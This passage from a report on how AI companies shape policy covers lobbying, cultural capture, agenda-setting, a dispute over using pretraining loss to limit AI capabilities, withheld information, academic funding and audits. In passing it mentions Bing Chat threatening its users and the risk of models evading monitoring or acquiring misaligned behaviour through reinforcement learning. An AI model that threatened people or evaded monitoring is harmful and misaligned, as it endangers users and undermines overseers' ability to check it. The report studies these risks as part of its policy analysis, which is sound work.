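People have recently moved in both directions between government and industry. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, once worked for Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo, a former governor of New York, as noted in Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Michael Kratsios was the US government's chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, then joined the AI data company Scale AI, and returned in 2025 as director of the White House Office of Science and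 Technology Policy. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI. These moves are public and easy to establish, but their effect on policy is much harder to determine, since a president who already favours light regulation will tend to appoint people who agree.

### Group identity, relationships and status

Cultural capture can happen without money or a job offer. Wei and colleagues take its three mechanisms from the legal scholar James Kwak, who wrote in 2013 about financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from someone they see as one of their own (group identity), someone in their social circle (relationship networks) or someone they look up to (status). An official may sincerely hold a view acquired this way.

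The interviews contained little evidence of group identity. Lobbyists appealed to officials of their own party, and in Europe they also appealed to the national interest in helping local AI companies. Nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with bankers.

Party loyalty may have become more useful since then. In *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, Shultz (2026) reports that Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC while Anthropic was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration, and that his few earlier donations had not gone to Republicans. Shultz sees Brown as the company's "Designated Conservative". The timing fits either an effort to present officials with someone from their own side or a change in Brown's political views.

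The evidence on relationship networks is mostly anecdotal. One interviewee described an executive at a major AI company whose many friendships were "a key input" into the company's influence. Influence through relationships is difficult to separate from advocacy because the same dinner can serve both. The two differ in why the official is persuaded, which a meeting log cannot show.

Seven interviewees raised status. Some described elected officials who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Others described a contest over who counts as an expert, in which executives opposed to regulation dismissed outsiders as out of date and claimed that only people who build AI understand it. This is difficult for officials because industry experts often do know more. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime.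 They gave legislators useful information mixed with points that served the company.

The AI industry's status can also fall. Chalfant reported that technology executives were still regular visitors to Capitol Hill in April 2026. By November, politicians could be attacked for associating with the industry. The winning Democrat in South Carolina had called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Politicians who once benefited from being photographed with a chief executive may now prefer to meet in private.

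### Proposed remedies

Wei and colleagues suggest more disclosure and stronger civil society organisations to address advocacy and donations. A think-tank executive had attended dinners "where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition", and compulsory disclosure would at least make such events visible. Most of the experts doubted transparency would be enough. An employee of an EU think tank expected publishing lobbyists' meetings with officials to help only slightly. But another interviewee thought existing US laws on lobbying and foreign agents worked well because the government enforced them strictly.

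The 2026 election supports the doubters, because donors gave very large sums even though much of the money was publicly traceable. Disclosure is also incomplete. Public First Action does not name its donors, and Anthropic's gifts are known because Anthropic announced them. Campaign Legal Center wants to close such gaps and enforce stricter separation between super PACs and candidates, but it believes that only ending unlimited election spending would solve the problem. That would mean overturning the legal framework the Supreme Court established in *Citizens United* in 2010.

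The proposed remedies for the revolving door are stricter limits on jobs after government, better ethics reviews and more attractive public careers. Interviewees said that ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest, so Wei and colleagues recommend funding and training for these offices. Tight job restrictions could keep out people with the technical knowledge that government lacks. Higher salaries and better working conditions avoid that problem, but government would have to compete with an industry that can pay far more.

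Many interviewees thought cultural capture was largely intractable. Laws can't stop legislators from admiring chief executives, though governments can recruit officials from more varied backgrounds and warn them about the effects of friendship and prestige.

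## How do companies shape the information and advice that officials rely on?

Officials also learn about AI from hearings, public consultations, research and the news, and companies can influence all of these. The taxonomy covers these channels under information capture and indirect capture.

### Agenda-setting

Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies set the agenda partly through general arguments against regulation. Companies told policymakers that rules would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, that more safety means less innovation, or that regulators should leave open-source models alone because these models drive economic growth.

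Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for such arguments by coding about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies are building it in line with American values. At the first hearing, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he hoped AI would one day help address climate change and cure cancer, but added that current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out Altman's qualification.

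Other examples are weaker evidence that senators learned these beliefs from the witnesses. Leach notes that both Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, and Senator Cory Booker said the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The highest estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from an academic, Stuart Russell. Senators may have brought some of these ideas with them, from earlier contact with companies or from elsewhere. A prediction that serves the industry can also turn out to be right.

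Companies can also steer officials towards some problems and away from others, for example by hosting workshops on which harms matter most. An AI ethics researcher told Wei that the focus on text and image generation allows military, police and surveillance uses to be ignored. The researcher said that when someone raises those uses, companies reply that the problem "has nothing to do with us". Interviewees also described companies pushing for rules on individual uses of AI instead of on general-purpose systems. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for such "precision regulation" at the first Senate hearing. These rules would put most duties on the businesses that deploy a model and few on its developer.

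A company that writes its own rules early may also provide the template for later laws. As examples, interviewees cited Anthropic's safety policy and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, both from 2023. Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), as summarised in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), makes the related argument that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

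California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, as the interviewees would have expected. Wei and colleagues caution that such agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation is often beneficial. Legislators can also write a more workable law if companies have already tried the practice. The public would lose out if legislators never considered a stricter rule because a ready-made one was available.

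### The dispute over perplexity

Companies can also influence policy through the choice of metrics. One interviewee complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, which draws attention away from AI's effects on jobs and inequality.

A current dispute concerns a metric for limiting AI. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become and to have safeguards ready before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, with lower figures being better. The commentator Mowshowitz called it a good candidate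 for one such measure (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first.

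Kaplan also argued that a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

So far this is only partly agenda-setting in the taxonomy's sense, because both companies are proposing limits for labs to adopt, not rules for governments to pass. But a limit that labs accept could still become the default for legislators. Each company also has an interest in a measure that constrains its rivals more than itself, though nothing in either proposal shows that this was the motive. The exchange did benefit the public, because both companies released loss figures that labs rarely share. But to find out which company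 was right, an official would need advisers who work for neither.

Technical arguments also shut people out of the debate. One interviewee said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics. Civil society groups with a stake in the policy may have nothing to contribute to a discussion of pretraining loss. Wei and colleagues add that technical discussion can improve regulation, and that the more moderate rules it tends to produce are sometimes better.

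### Information management

Companies know far more about their systems than governments do, and they exploit that advantage through information management. In early 2024, interviewees mainly cited OpenAI, which disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and the general secrecy about training data. Some companies also said they had no information about how their data suppliers treated workers. Others publicised hand-picked examples of responsible use, which suggested there was less need for regulation.

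*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant launched in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them, so nobody outside the company could learn from the episode.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. A firm may withhold information about a model to keep it from rivals rather than regulators, but regulators end up equally uninformed.

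Wei and colleagues recommend reporting and monitoring requirements, which would give regulators more information and let them verify what companies tell them. Casper and colleagues argue that such requirements should come early. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, for example by making them document risks. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. Companies may object that the information could lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

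The California and New York laws now do part of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents from January 2027, The Paypers reported in November 2026. A February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions by Casper and colleagues marked the United States as lacking all three kinds of requirement.

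The laws follow the recommendation more closely on reporting than on verification. A safety framework is a company's own account of its practices, and a company may fail to notice an incident or play it down. Whistleblowers can correct some of this if they come forward. The RAISE Act's penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, or no more than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer it covers. Officials also can't learn from frameworks and incident reports what data went into a model, which was one of the interviewees' original complaints.

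### Information overload

Companies can also cause information overload by sending officials more material than they can process, so that the officials scrutinise policy less closely. Only one interviewee, a policy analyst, raised this, noting that many companies had submitted comments on the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Wei and colleagues say this may be a limited example.

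Tran and colleagues have since studied public comments on a much larger scale. US agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. The team gathered 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies, and kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments submitted on them. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

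A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society organisations 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that companies can achieve information capture through comments alone. This counts against one version of the overload argument, in which companies overwhelm regulators with more technical evidence than anyone else can supply.

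Their study provides much less evidence about flooding. The team removed comments under two pages, reports attached to comments, and identical or nearly identical comments from organised campaigns. Agencies receive all of this material, and the taxonomy lists a comment drive as one example of overload. Holding length constant also hides any burden that companies impose by writing very long comments. The team dropped the campaigns because earlier research found that they have little measurable effect on final rules. Groups other than AI companies might also use such campaigns, and the team's example of duplicate comments came from people in the entertainment industry who opposed AI companies' proposals on copyright.

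Wei and colleagues count trade associations as industry, but Tran and colleagues put them in a separate category from businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms submit informal comments while their associations make the legal case. If so, the figures for businesses understate what industry as a whole supplies.

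The team also found that 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of the citations commenters made to their own organisation's work. These 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses. About 16 percent of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40 percent for universities. This contradicts the statement in Tran and colleagues' discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often.

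None of this measures influence on the rules, because a commenter can supply plenty of evidence without changing them. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Academic capture

Officials who distrust company information may turn to universities and think tanks, but these often depend on the same companies. Interviewees said industry funding shapes which questions researchers study. Universities also lack the computing power to work on the largest models, so their researchers collaborate with companies that have it. A leader at a US think tank thought these collaborations favoured research useful to the company over purely exploratory work.

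One interviewee described standing in a small circle of people at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, who were all very critical of corporate influence. When the interviewee asked how many had ever been affiliated with Google's AI lab DeepMind, a large percentage said they had. The anecdote suggests that industry ties are common even among critics, and that these ties don't necessarily stop people from criticizing companies.

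Broader figures show a similar pattern. Casper and colleagues reproduce a finding from Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* that a large majority of the computer science faculty studied had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. They also note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta ranked among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These figures measure contact with industry, but not whether it altered anyone's conclusions.

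A company may not have to change researchers' views to influence the advice officials receive. It can promote researchers who already agree with it, through advisory boards, endowed professorships or payments that free them from teaching. Suppose that five professors think general-purpose AI needs new laws and five think existing laws are enough, and that each publishes two papers a year. A company gives the second group computing power and time off teaching, and their output doubles. Officials now see 20 papers a year against new laws and 10 in favour. Every paper is sincere, and no professor has changed their mind. An investigation into the integrity of individual researchers would find nothing wrong, because the company's influence came from choosing which researchers to support.

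*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with 17 authors, argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit to far-reaching measures. Casper and colleagues are concerned that the article did not disclose five authors' business affiliations. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what these were.

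Casper and colleagues compare such calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by demanding more research. Readers should have known about the affiliations. But undisclosed interests do not make an argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people with varied interests support this one. The article also called for incident reporting and a registry, though it gave regulators no particular role in either. The tobacco comparison fits best when someone demands evidence but opposes the disclosure rules that would produce it.

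### Auditors, journalists and the public

Interviewees who discussed private regulator capture worried that auditors of AI systems lack independence and have poor incentives. Auditors and companies also attend the same events, which can create the kind of social ties that softened financial regulation before 2008. Companies have an advantage in standards bodies because they can afford to send more people.

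Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that makes it the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). The audits could supply the verification that the California and New York laws largely lack. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who finds serious problems risks losing the client. Wei and colleagues propose funding private regulators independently of the industry they check.

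Media capture can be as simple as paying for sponsored articles or co-hosting events with a news outlet. Journalists may also come to share the views of executives they know or admire. Interviewees thought this was happening, but one said that many outlets are "super anti-tech".

Companies use public relations to appeal directly to the public. One expert cited a trade association's $25 million advertising campaign about beneficial uses of AI. An economist worried that AI companies would copy Uber, which had used its app to urge customers to take political action. A company with a popular chatbot could use it the same way. Advertising does not always win public support, though, as the local votes against data centres in 2026 showed.

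### Reducing the dependence on industry

Wei and colleagues' remedies for these mechanisms mostly aim to give officials other sources of knowledge. They recommend research funding from outside industry, more non-industry careers for AI researchers, and public computing resources for universities. Leach is wary of public computing projects. In 2020 a federal commission under Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, recommended a national AI research infrastructure to "democratise" access. Drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, Leach argues that such projects spend public money on the large-scale AI research that suits the industry. Much would depend on who owned the computers and who decided which projects could use them. If a public programme rented computers from the big cloud companies, researchers would still depend on those companies.

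Government also needs its own technical staff, who can check a company's claims without owing the company anything. Wei and colleagues mention full funding for NIST as one measure. Staff whom companies pay for, as in some congressional offices, cannot fill this need.

Access for civil society matters most before a proposal is drafted. A policy executive at an EU think tank said that this stage is potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like, and that powerful companies may be more involved then. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that universities and civil society groups provide plenty of evidence when an agency asks for it. Requests for information, which agencies can issue before they write a rule, are therefore a promising way to involve these groups early. Wei and colleagues warn that wider consultation can slow policymaking, which is a concern because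 AI develops quickly. Consulting people before drafting starts would probably take less time than reopening a finished draft.
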